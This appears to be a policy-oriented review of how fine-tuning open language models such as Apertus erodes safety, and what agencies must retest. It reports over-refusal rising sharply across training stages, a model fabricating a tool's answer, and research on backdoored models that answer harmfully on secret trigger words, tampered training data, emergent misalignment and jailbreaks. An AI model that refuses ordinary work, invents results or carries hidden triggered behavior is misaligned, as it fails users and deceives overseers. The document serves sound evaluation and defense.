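The formula does not protect general knowledge, writing ability or other languages either. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice science questions, where the right answer is always a single letter. Some of the models then answered unrelated, open-ended questions with a single letter.

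### The first evidence from harmless data

Much of the later research builds on experiments that Qi and colleagues published in 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with suitable answers. They trained each model on one pass through the data. For Llama-2, they used Meta's recommended settings and trained all the weights.

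To test the models, the team wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
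| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset comes with its own standing instructions.)

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its alignment training as it learns something new. Or fine-tuning may upset the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, since these datasets train the model to do what the user asks.

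The loss also varied by category. In both models, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories. An agency that looks only at an average could miss a large change in the category that matters most to it, such as fraud for an office that pays benefits.

### The Canadian study

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council asked whether results like these hold up when the experiment is repeated. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on versions of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets without any safety-related questions. They cut Alpaca down so that each dataset had 14,624 examples.

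The team trained adapters for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each one. They repeated every run five times, each time with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In all, they tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints.

Their test was SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, from hate speech and terrorism to unqualified medical advice. The score is the share of requests that the model fulfills, so a higher score is worse. A separate model judges the answers. (In the benchmark developers' own check, it agreed with human raters at 81 percent on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance.)

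Fine-tuning substantially increased the score in every combination of model and dataset. The paper shows these increases only in charts, without exact figures, but it does give figures for the variation between random seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in random seed scored 0.73 and 0.82, a gap of about 40 requests out of 440.

Testing the same model twice also gave different results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0.7, a fine-tuned model's score varied more between repeated tests than the base model's. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one Llama model rebuked the user on one attempt and produced xenophobic remarks on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 worsened Llama's average score but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

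In an experiment on the cause of the damage, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but with answers Llama had written itself. The damage was far smaller than with the datasets' original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The training procedure was the same, so most of the harm seems to come from new content or format in the original answers.

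Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions. If they fine-tuned the pretrained versions, part of the increase may not come from lost safety training. A pretrained model often fails to answer requests properly, whether or not they are harmful, so teaching it to follow instructions would also raise its score on harmful requests.

The scores give some reason for suspicion. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the same benchmark of 34.5 percent for the version of Llama-3.2-1B that is certainly instruction-tuned, and 38.4 percent after fine-tuning it in English. The comparison is rough because that study used different and much less data. Either way, the Canadian results are useful for showing how much scores vary, but they are weaker evidence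 of how much safety a properly aligned model loses.

### Adapters, training settings and data

Training an adapter does not reliably protect against drift, even though it changes far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights, while Fraser and colleagues and Hawkins and colleagues trained adapters, and all three groups found models that complied with more harmful requests afterwards. An adapter trained on deliberately harmful data can remove nearly all refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which adapted models, including a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1 percent.

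An adapter's strength can matter even when its file is small. LoRA multiplies the added weights by a scaling factor, and Hawkins and colleagues compared factors of 2 and 8. Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2 percent of harmful English requests before fine-tuning. After training on harmless English data, it complied with 44.1 percent at a factor of 2 and 65.5 percent at a factor of 8.

The learning rate works in a similar way, because larger steps move the weights further from the tested ones. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the model lose more of its safety. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that the problem often comes from poor settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe answers from 16 percent to about 5 percent without hurting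 performance on the task. The test used keyword matching, which can mistake an unusually worded refusal for a harmful answer. Still, choosing settings carefully takes little extra work, and an agency should ask its contractor which ones it used.

Training for longer has no consistent effect on harmfulness. Fraser and colleagues saw the harmfulness score rise or stay high with more epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, also at the National Research Council, usually saw harm increase in the first or second epoch and then fall, for reasons that are unclear. Testing an early checkpoint can therefore overstate or understate the final model's harmfulness.

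The training data is the hardest factor to judge by eye. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats especially damaging, although they look harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards held up better when the fine-tuning data differed from the data used for alignment training, with harmfulness scores up to 10.33 percent lower. An agency can check how similar the two datasets are only if the publisher has released its alignment data.

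### Drift in other languages

Government translation tools work in several languages, but most safety tests are in English, so Hawkins and colleagues examined what those tests can miss. They translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages, including Portuguese, Greek, Danish and Hindi. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each on one language at a time. Counting repeated runs and variations, they evaluated 357 models on versions of SORRY-Bench that native speakers had checked.

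Gemma-3-4B showed the risk most clearly. Fine-tuning it in English barely changed its English score. After the researchers fine-tuned it in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. But non-English training generally lowered its compliance in English, so an agency that tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer.

The effect differed between models. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful requests in English after fine-tuning in every training language, but its compliance in the training language itself rose in only half of the cases. Across all models, about two-thirds of the versions fine-tuned in a language other than English showed a larger relative increase in compliance in that language than the English-tuned version showed in English.

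A general ability test would not have revealed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a shortened version of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and found no consistent relationship between changes in knowledge and changes in safety. Some models became more compliant as their knowledge scores fell, others as their scores rose. This is a reason not to infer much about refusals from Ticino's better translation score, since they could have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

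The largest models in the main experiments had 4 billion weights, half as many as Apertus 8B, and larger models may behave differently, the researchers warn. The experiments also did not cover Italian, Romanian or Ukrainian.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can affect more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Fraser and colleagues recount that Betley's team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

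Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Llama-3.3-70B is about as large as the bigger version of Apertus, so size alone does not prevent the effect.

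The damage is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers could be badly misaligned on some questions and not on others. They also tried different learning schedules to teach the narrow task without the side effects, but none produced clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training error. Careful settings may limit the loss of refusals after harmless training, but the schedules tested here did not solve this problem.

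Some models misbehave only on prompts that resemble their training data, a pattern known as conditional misalignment. A short list of test questions can easily miss this, so an agency has to include prompts that look like its own documents in its tests, as well as general ones.

Most agencies should not expect a change as dramatic as the one in the financial example, because they would be training on material such as accurate translations rather than on bad answers such as insecure code or reckless investment advice. South Korea's plan to fine-tune on security data and software vulnerabilities is closer to the risky cases, though describing a flaw is still different from inserting one into a user's code.

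Fine-tuning on harmless data can still change how a model behaves on unrelated topics. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names made GPT-4.1 answer general questions as someone in the 19th century might. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, the kind an agency would normally run in its own data center.

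### Protecting refusals during training

The usual training objective does nothing to preserve a model's refusals. The simplest remedy is to mix examples of harmful requests with proper refusals into the fine-tuning data. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 5.5 percent. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the rate to 31.8 percent, or to 21.8 percent when they added 250 such examples. Adding 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1 percent.

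Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, constrain the training itself. A layer in a language model multiplies its input, h, by its weights, W. If both change a little during fine-tuning, the result changes by roughly

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

where W₀ and h₀ are the original values. (A further factor, the same for both terms, does not affect the argument.) The second term comes from changes to the layer's own weights. The first comes from changes in what earlier layers pass on, known as activations. Holding only one of them steady leaves the other free to alter the output, so the researchers constrain both.

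For the weights, they run harmful prompts through the original model and collect the inputs, X, that a layer receives when the model correctly refuses. They then want every update to satisfy

ΔWX ≈ 0

so that the layer treats those inputs as it did before. To get there, they find the directions in which X hardly varies and remove the part of each update that lies outside them. The model can still learn its new task in the directions that remain.

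For the activations, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into many separate features. They record the features linked to refusal before fine-tuning and penalize the model when they move:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The safety loss is the average squared distance from the recorded values, and λ sets its weight in the training objective. This loss increases when refusals weaken, and ordinary fine-tuning does not include such a term.

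The method worked well in the team's own tests. The table gives harm scores averaged over three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news and solving school mathematics problems. The score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier marked as unsafe.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With both constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 9.8 |
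| Mistral-7B | 64.5 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 | 10.1 |

With the constraints, task accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of their original safety survived. The method is also sensitive to settings. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate, the harm score rose from 53 to 80 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 35 to 68 with the constraints.

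The method preserves a fairly narrow set of behaviors, keeping the model's reactions to certain explicit harmful prompts close to what they were. The team did not measure over-refusal and acknowledges that subtler attacks and much larger models need further work. An agency would also need full access to the weights and a good sparse autoencoder, which takes considerable computing power to train. The findings of Ponkshe et al. raise a more basic doubt, since a method that protects a safety region of the model will struggle if the model also needs that region for useful tasks.

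Some methods meant to keep fine-tuned models safe have made them less safe or less accurate. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that two of them, Vaccine and SAP, can worsen the damage to safety when the training data is harmless, because their designers built them around harmful examples. In one experiment with Vaccine, attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time. SafeLoRA adjusts an adapter after training to keep it close to the model's safety behavior. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried it, the Llama models generally became safer but less accurate, by as much as nine percentage points on science questions. On the same task, Qwen-3-8B became both less safe and less accurate.

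Most of these methods focus on average safety. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often the fine-tuned model does worse than the original, so that improvements on easy prompts can't offset new failures on others. This is closer to what an agency needs, because one bad answer can harm someone even if the model is safe on average.

An agency might instead leave the model unchanged and put a separate filter in front of it. But the filter is also a model, and fine-tuning changes its behavior too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that the refusal rate of Granite Guardian, IBM's safety filter, fell from 85 percent to zero after training on entirely harmless data.

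### Why screening the data is not enough

Checking training examples for harmful content cannot replace testing the fine-tuned model, because harmless examples can also weaken safety and a filter would not flag them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken safety severely.

Filters may miss even obvious cases. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful instructions through three moderation tools, and the best flagged 17. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so a stronger filter helps. But neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of ten examples that contained no toxic words and trained the model to identify itself as absolutely obedient. After ten epochs on those examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3 percent of the test prompts.

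Clarke and colleagues have since also found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of a dataset that somebody has tampered with, although one would expect it to dilute the effect. The tampered dataset may have little effect when a model trains on it alone. When the researchers added clean data of a similar kind, the same dataset gave the model a hidden behavior that appeared mainly when the prompt contained a certain feature.

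An agency could therefore approve two datasets separately, even after a trial run with each, and still get a bad model from combining them. The risk is realistic for a tool like Ticino's, which Artificialy trained in several stages on different collections. The researchers designed their data to cause this effect, and there is no evidence that ordinary office archives do the same. But an agency that uses outside data cannot rule out tampering by reading it.

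Testing the final model is therefore necessary, but it can miss hidden behavior. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of ordinary test prompts and to 63.3 percent when the prompt included a few secret words. A tester who didn't know those words would have found the model fairly safe.

### When fine-tuning changes little or improves safety

Harmless fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it became safer on average. OpenAI ran its own safety check before releasing the fine-tuned model to them, according to its log, and may have added other protections. An agency that fine-tunes an open model does not get this help. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini fulfilled few hateful requests, but when it did, its responses were sometimes more toxic than the original model's.

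Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide stronger contrary evidence because they used open models and chose settings for the best performance on the task, as a practitioner would. They asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it judged harmful for the most accurate version of each model.

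| Model | Before | Math problems | Science with reasoning | Yes/no reading questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Apart from the last column, the two 8B models hardly changed, and Qwen-3-4B became much safer. The two very high figures under multiple choice are misleading because those models had learned to answer with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The models had lost the ability to answer at all, which is a serious fault but a different one from giving unsafe answers.

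Testers can also wrongly conclude that fine-tuning made a model safer. In the experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer ordinary ones, so it had probably become worse in general rather than safer.

Even the direction of the change can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on math problems, was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another benchmark. Results differ even more between studies. After fine-tuning on the same collection of math problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave 6.9 percent harmful answers in their study, while Peng and colleagues reported 66.7 percent for the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two teams used different prompts, judges and training settings. An agency therefore cannot apply a published figure to its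 own model.

Some of the variation in scores is measurement noise, and some comes from differences between models. If the same model gets different scores on the same test, the difference is noise, and repeating the test will average it out. Models trained with different seeds have different weights, so a difference in their scores may reflect a real difference in behavior. An agency that retrains with the same data and settings has a new model, and the old test result may be off by several points.

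The increases of 12 to 26 points that Qi and colleagues found and the fourfold rise in Portuguese are too large to attribute to chance of this kind. But Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 5.1 to 6.9 percent amounts to about 34 more harmful answers out of 1,840, and a single run is not enough to tell whether the training caused them.

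## What the publisher tests and what is left to each agency

A publisher tests a shared model extensively before release, but later training can change much of the behavior it tests. An agency that fine-tunes the model can rely on the publisher's records of the training data and, with some care, on its findings about dangerous knowledge. The agency has to repeat tests of refusals, bias, languages and similar behavior, and only the agency can find out whether the model does the agency's work well.

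Apertus 1.5, the successor to the model behind Ticino's translation tool, is a good example because its team published scores for each stage of training as well as for the finished model. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the release tests. The team also released a checkpoint for each main stage, so an agency can choose where to start its own training, and that choice greatly affects refusals.

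### Safety training and benchmarks

After pretraining, the 8B model went through five further stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns from examples of requests and good answers.
2. Long-context fine-tuning: the model trains on inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, mixed with shorter ones.
3. Reinforcement learning: software rewards answers that it can check, such as solutions to math problems.
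4. Preference training: another model scores several answers to each prompt, and training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.
5. Charter alignment: a judge model comments on answers in light of the Swiss AI Charter, and training moves the model toward answers that follow the comments.

The team concentrated safety training in the last two stages. Of the 3.7 million text conversations in the first stage, only about 16,000 teach the model to refuse.

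The team then ran roughly 50 text benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages, bias, toxicity and tool use. It kept some of them out of development, because repeatedly adjusting a model to raise a score makes the score overstate how good the model is. The team used only three safety benchmarks to guide the alignment work and kept the others as a check.

For general ability, the team held out six benchmarks. Between supervised fine-tuning and release, the 8B model's average rose by 7.7 points on the development benchmarks and by 3.5 points on the held-out ones. The improvement was therefore real, but perhaps smaller than the development scores suggest. (The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough.)

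Test questions can also leak into the training data. Xu and colleagues searched the text data for overlaps with 595 benchmarks. The search flagged 9,114 samples in one multilingual dataset, and they estimate that about 71 percent of these were translated benchmark questions. An agency that adds multilingual data from the internet could have the same problem and get inflated scores.

On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the released 8B model complied with 1.3 percent of direct requests. It complied with 31.5 percent when the requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to get around refusals. So even before an agency changes it, the model is fairly safe with ordinary users but much less so with those who use jailbreaks.

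### Manual review and outside testers

A model can have good average scores and still be too dangerous to release. Xu and colleagues therefore treat safety differently from performance, and one risk that is both likely and severe is enough to block a release. Team members test every release candidate by hand on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse, disinformation, health advice and false claims about private individuals. The safety and security lead recommends whether to publish each candidate.

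The reviewers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet. The Serbian results were weaker. The candidates consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages, but not in Serbian. The team released the model anyway, on the grounds that it did better than other widely used open models.

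A publisher can reasonably decide whether to release a model by comparing it with other models, but that is the wrong standard for an agency. A health office that answers questions in Serbian needs to know whether the answers are safe, and knowing that other models are worse doesn't help it much.

The review also has gaps that matter to public bodies. The team did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. It only partly tested suicide and self-harm, and did little testing on nonviolent crime because laws differ between countries. It ran out of time to add a planned benchmark on how people relate to AI systems.

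Three outside organizations got early access to the models for safety testing. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks, and the Spiez Laboratory, a federal body, tested their knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. The defense department's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk.

A month before release, about 50 engineers and other experts from another 15 organizations tested whether the weights were ready for use. One of the organizations, OnPrem.ai, found that the 70B model sometimes called an external tool and then made up the tool's answer instead of waiting for it. The cause was a faulty configuration file rather than the weights. OnPrem.ai also found that compressing the models to 8 bits per number was nearly harmless, but compressing one part of the 8B model to 4 bits made it produce invalid numbers.

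Every release candidate also has to pass about 65 automated compatibility checks. These cover prompt format, endless repetition, image and audio input, the separation of the model's reasoning from its answer, and tool calls. An agency may need these checks more than a weapons review, because it can easily break any of these functions when it fine-tunes, converts or compresses a model.

The team had a similar problem when charter alignment seemed to damage the 70B model's math, so it left that stage out of the release. The team later traced the damage to inconsistent settings in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. An agency whose fine-tuned model suddenly does worse should check its software settings before blaming the training data.

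### Refusals and dangerous knowledge

Xu and colleagues argue that the publisher of an open model has to test both its refusals and what it could contribute to serious harm if it no longer refused, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The team therefore tests variants of each candidate that don't refuse, and gives the outside evaluators access to them. It concludes that limited capability protects against misuse of Apertus more than alignment does.

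The argument is about deliberate misuse, but it is also useful to an agency concerned about accidental changes, because test results on refusals can go out of date sooner than results on knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but its knowledge seems to change less. On WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge, the 8B model scored between 50.7 and 53.4 percent at every stage from supervised fine-tuning to release. Over the same stages, its refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent.

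An agency training on residence permits or court letters can probably rely on the publisher's findings about dangerous knowledge, because its data adds none. South Korea's planned model, however, would be trained on data about software vulnerabilities. That data could add the kind of knowledge the publisher tested for, so whoever fine-tunes on it would have to repeat that assessment.

### How behavior changes between stages

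The table shows the 8B model's scores in percent. The first column includes long-context fine-tuning, and the last column is the released model. Higher scores are better, except for over-refusal, where lower is better, and hazardous knowledge, where the team has no preferred direction.

| Behavior | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Preference training | Charter alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
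| Over-refusal, hard prompts | 3.6 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| Following the charter | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Recognizing toxic text | 53.8 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 62.9 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Calling tools correctly | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 51.7 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The over-refusal figures come from the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look harmful but mostly aren't. Some of the prompts should be refused, so Xu and colleagues rely on the trend rather than the absolute rate. The released model will not refuse four out of five ordinary letters, but an asylum statement that describes torture looks much more like an OR-Bench prompt than an ordinary letter does.

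Nearly all of the rise came during preference training, even though the judge model at that stage scored the 8B model's answers only for helpfulness. Some of the prompts were about safety, and the judge may have rated a polite refusal as the most helpful answer to any prompt that looked dangerous.

The 70B model shows even more clearly that a team can make a model refuse more harmless requests without training it on any safety examples. Its over-refusal rate rose from 2.9 to 24.7 percent during reinforcement learning on a mixture of math, code, instruction-following, reasoning and similar tasks, with no safety category. The rate then rose to 67.6 percent with preference training.

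The results on long documents follow a different pattern. RULER measures whether a model can find and combine pieces of information in a long text, and HELMET covers tasks closer to real work. For these two benchmarks, the table separates ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which used inputs of at most 16,384 tokens, from the long-context stage that followed.

| 8B checkpoint | RULER, 8k tokens | RULER, 128k tokens | HELMET, 128k tokens |
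|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 85.9 | 61.5 | 36.5 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| After long-context fine-tuning | 86.8 | 59.5 | 21.1 |
| Released | 87.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the score on short texts, but the score at 128,000 tokens (a few hundred pages) fell by more than two-thirds. Training on long inputs recovered almost all of the loss on the RULER benchmark but only part of it on HELMET, which is less reassuring for anyone who wants to summarize case files.

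An agency that fine-tunes on short letters could cause the same damage without noticing, because its tests would probably be short letters too. The loss might be smaller, since the agency would train on far less data than the publisher did. Only a test can show how large the loss is, and an office that translates only letters doesn't need to run one.

### Choosing a checkpoint

For most agencies, the released model is the sensible starting point. The manual review and outside testing covered release candidates, and the published HarmBench scores are for the released models. If an agency starts from an earlier checkpoint, most of this evidence does not apply to its model, even before fine-tuning.

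A translation office has some reason to do so anyway, because it needs a model that rarely refuses, and the 8B checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning refused only 3.6 percent of the hard prompts. However, that model follows the charter about half as well and is worse at recognizing toxic text. It could be acceptable for a closed tool with trained staff and a single task, but it would be a poor choice for a public chatbot.

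The pretrained checkpoint is harder to justify, because the agency would have to supply and test all of the alignment training itself.

As a middle way, an agency could fine-tune an earlier checkpoint and then run the publisher's charter alignment itself, since the recipe is public. For the 8B model, this stage took two hours on 128 processors, or 256 processor-hours, which a contractor could rent. But Xu and colleagues did not try it on a model that somebody else had fine-tuned in between, so an agency would be experimenting. Repeating the preference training as well might bring back the over-refusal.

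None of the published scores predicts what a model will still be able to do after an agency fine-tunes it. The effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the starting model, as the medical project *MeditronFO* (2026) shows. It fine-tuned six models on the same medical data and compared each with its base under the same settings. On multiple-choice questions, both sizes of Apertus and the American model OLMo improved strongly, while the EuroLLM and Gemma models did not improve. All six improved on open-ended health questions. An agency choosing between two checkpoints would do best to fine-tune both on a sample of its data and compare the results.

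The agency should record which checkpoint it starts from and measure drift from that checkpoint. If it starts from the supervised checkpoint but compares its results with the released model, it will mistake the effects of the missing alignment stages for damage caused by its own data. EPFL's account of Ticino doesn't say which checkpoint Artificialy started from, so the right baseline for measuring drift there is unclear.

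### Which results an agency can reuse

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard safety card for open models. The card would state that safety results apply only to the release and checkpoint that the developer tested, and that anyone who modifies the model needs a new evaluation. This is the right default, but it is too coarse for planning because some results hold up much better than others after fine-tuning.

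The table below is an inference from the published evidence. Neither the Apertus team nor any regulator has issued such a list.

| Result | What the agency should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and licenses of the publisher's training data | Reuse | Later training cannot change what went into the base model; the agency adds a record of its own data |
| Dangerous knowledge | Reuse, unless local data adds such knowledge | Scores hardly moved between stages |
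| Refusals of harmful requests | Repeat | Harmless data has weakened them in many experiments |
| Over-refusal | Repeat | It rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent between checkpoints of one model |
| Bias and toxicity | Repeat | Toxicity recognition rose by 28 points between checkpoints |
| Languages | Repeat in every working language | Safety differs by language, and fine-tuning in one language can affect others |
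| Long documents | Repeat if the tool will handle them | Training on short texts can destroy this ability |
| Tool use | Repeat if the tool will call other software | Scores rose and then fell within the publisher's own training |
| Quality on the agency's task | Produce | The publisher doesn't have the agency's documents or its standard for a good answer |
| Behavior with the agency's users | Produce | Only the agency knows who will use the tool and what they will ask |
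| Legal limits | Produce | The law and the office's mandate decide what the tool may do |

Data provenance is the most valuable thing an agency can reuse, and few publishers document it as thoroughly as the Apertus team, which lists every dataset with its version and license. The team also removed personal details from the data and used a training method that limits word-for-word memorization. For images and audio, however, it relied on filtering by those datasets' creators. To protect privacy, the team relied more on these precautions than on testing the finished model for leaks, so an agency worried about leaks should run such tests.

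For the languages row, even a publisher that tests carefully may not cover every translation direction an agency needs. Xu and colleagues tested translation on Swiss government texts in German, French, Italian and English, which is close to what a canton needs. They also report results for translation from English into Romanian, and from English and Czech into Ukrainian. A migration office in Ticino needs translation from Romanian and Ukrainian into Italian, and would have to test that itself.

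To repeat a test, an agency also has to run the original checkpoint and its fine-tuned version on the same equipment, not just compare a new score with a published one. The team found that prompt formats, errors in converting checkpoints and the software that runs the model can all shift scores without anyone noticing, so it refused to mix results from its own two serving systems.

The manual review is an important part of the publisher's work, but agencies cannot repeat it on their own models using public material. The publisher released its automated evaluation code and kept the manual review criteria private because they could help people with bad intentions. Agencies can request the review report to learn what the reviewers concluded.

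### Three ways to divide the testing

The law mostly makes the agency responsible for the tests, but the agency does not have to run all of them itself. The publisher could test every derivative, each agency could test its own, or a shared service could run the tests for many agencies.

| | Publisher | Agency | Shared service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model, but not the agency's work | Knows the work, but rarely safety testing | Knows testing, and needs the agency's help with the work |
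| Confidential data | Weights or documents have to leave the agency | Everything stays inside | Everything can stay inside if the service tests on site |
| Independence | Has an interest in its own model looking good | Often relies on the team or contractor that built the tool | Good, if it is separate from both |
| Cost | Grows with every derivative | Every agency pays for much the same work | Agencies share the cost of building the tests |

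The publisher has the specialists to do the testing, but Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open models often have no practical means of monitoring what others build. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the result, in which a model passes its evaluation, other people modify it, and no mechanism exists for testing the new versions before use. The number of modified versions is also daunting. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models.

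Publishers don't want the job either. When the organization Current AI built a chatbot on Apertus, Petersen stressed in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that EPFL doesn't operate the chatbot or manage its deployment or user data. A publisher could still test a few derivatives for agencies that ask. But a model fine-tuned on case files may have memorized parts of them, so even sending the weights to the publisher could disclose confidential data.

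Having each agency run its own tests avoids that problem and gives the work to the people who know the task. But an agency without specialists will probably leave the testing to its contractor, as seems to have happened in Ticino. Agency testing also raises a question of fairness. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way of testing finished applications, acknowledges that such testing may shift the burden away from the companies that develop the models. Testing by agencies could likewise shift it away from public publishers.

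### Shared services in Taiwan and at the United Nations

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs runs part of a shared service, the *Government AI Trial Platform (TryAI)*, which gives central government bodies access to more than 32 language models, including TAIDE. Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center evaluates all of them, so agencies don't each have to test the same models. Every agency gets 100 accounts, limited computing power and an isolated environment where it can see only the data it has uploaded.

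Agencies can also upload documents to "train" their own assistants and move the result to their own servers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs does not explain whether this training changes a model's weights or only adds retrieval, and it describes no new evaluation afterwards. It rewards agencies with extra computing for sharing the assistants they have trained. If the weights do change, an untested derivative could spread between agencies, even though every original model on the platform has passed an evaluation. The evaluation center would be the obvious body to test these derivatives.

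The second example comes from the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to the UN system. It worked with an EPFL laboratory to test an assistant that uses Apertus to answer questions about World Bank documents. According to EPFL (2026), UNICC contributed the operational context and EPFL the research methods. The project can serve as an example of how to share the work, but it provides no evidence about drift because the assistant uses retrieval rather than fine-tuning.

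Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, tested four things and compared the results with the same system running on OpenAI's GPT-5:

- Harmful requests: on HarmBench, the Apertus system complied with 2.2 percent according to the benchmark's official judge, and GPT-5 with none.
- Questions outside its remit: the Apertus system declined 35 percent of 200 trivia questions, and GPT-5 declined 86.5 percent.
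- Facts from the documents: 69 percent of the Apertus system's answers to simple questions were correct, against 84.7 percent for GPT-5. For questions that often drew on several passages, the figures were 58.5 and 85.7 percent.
- False premises: the Apertus system went along with 92.7 percent of false claims in neutrally worded questions, and GPT-5 with 81.8 percent.

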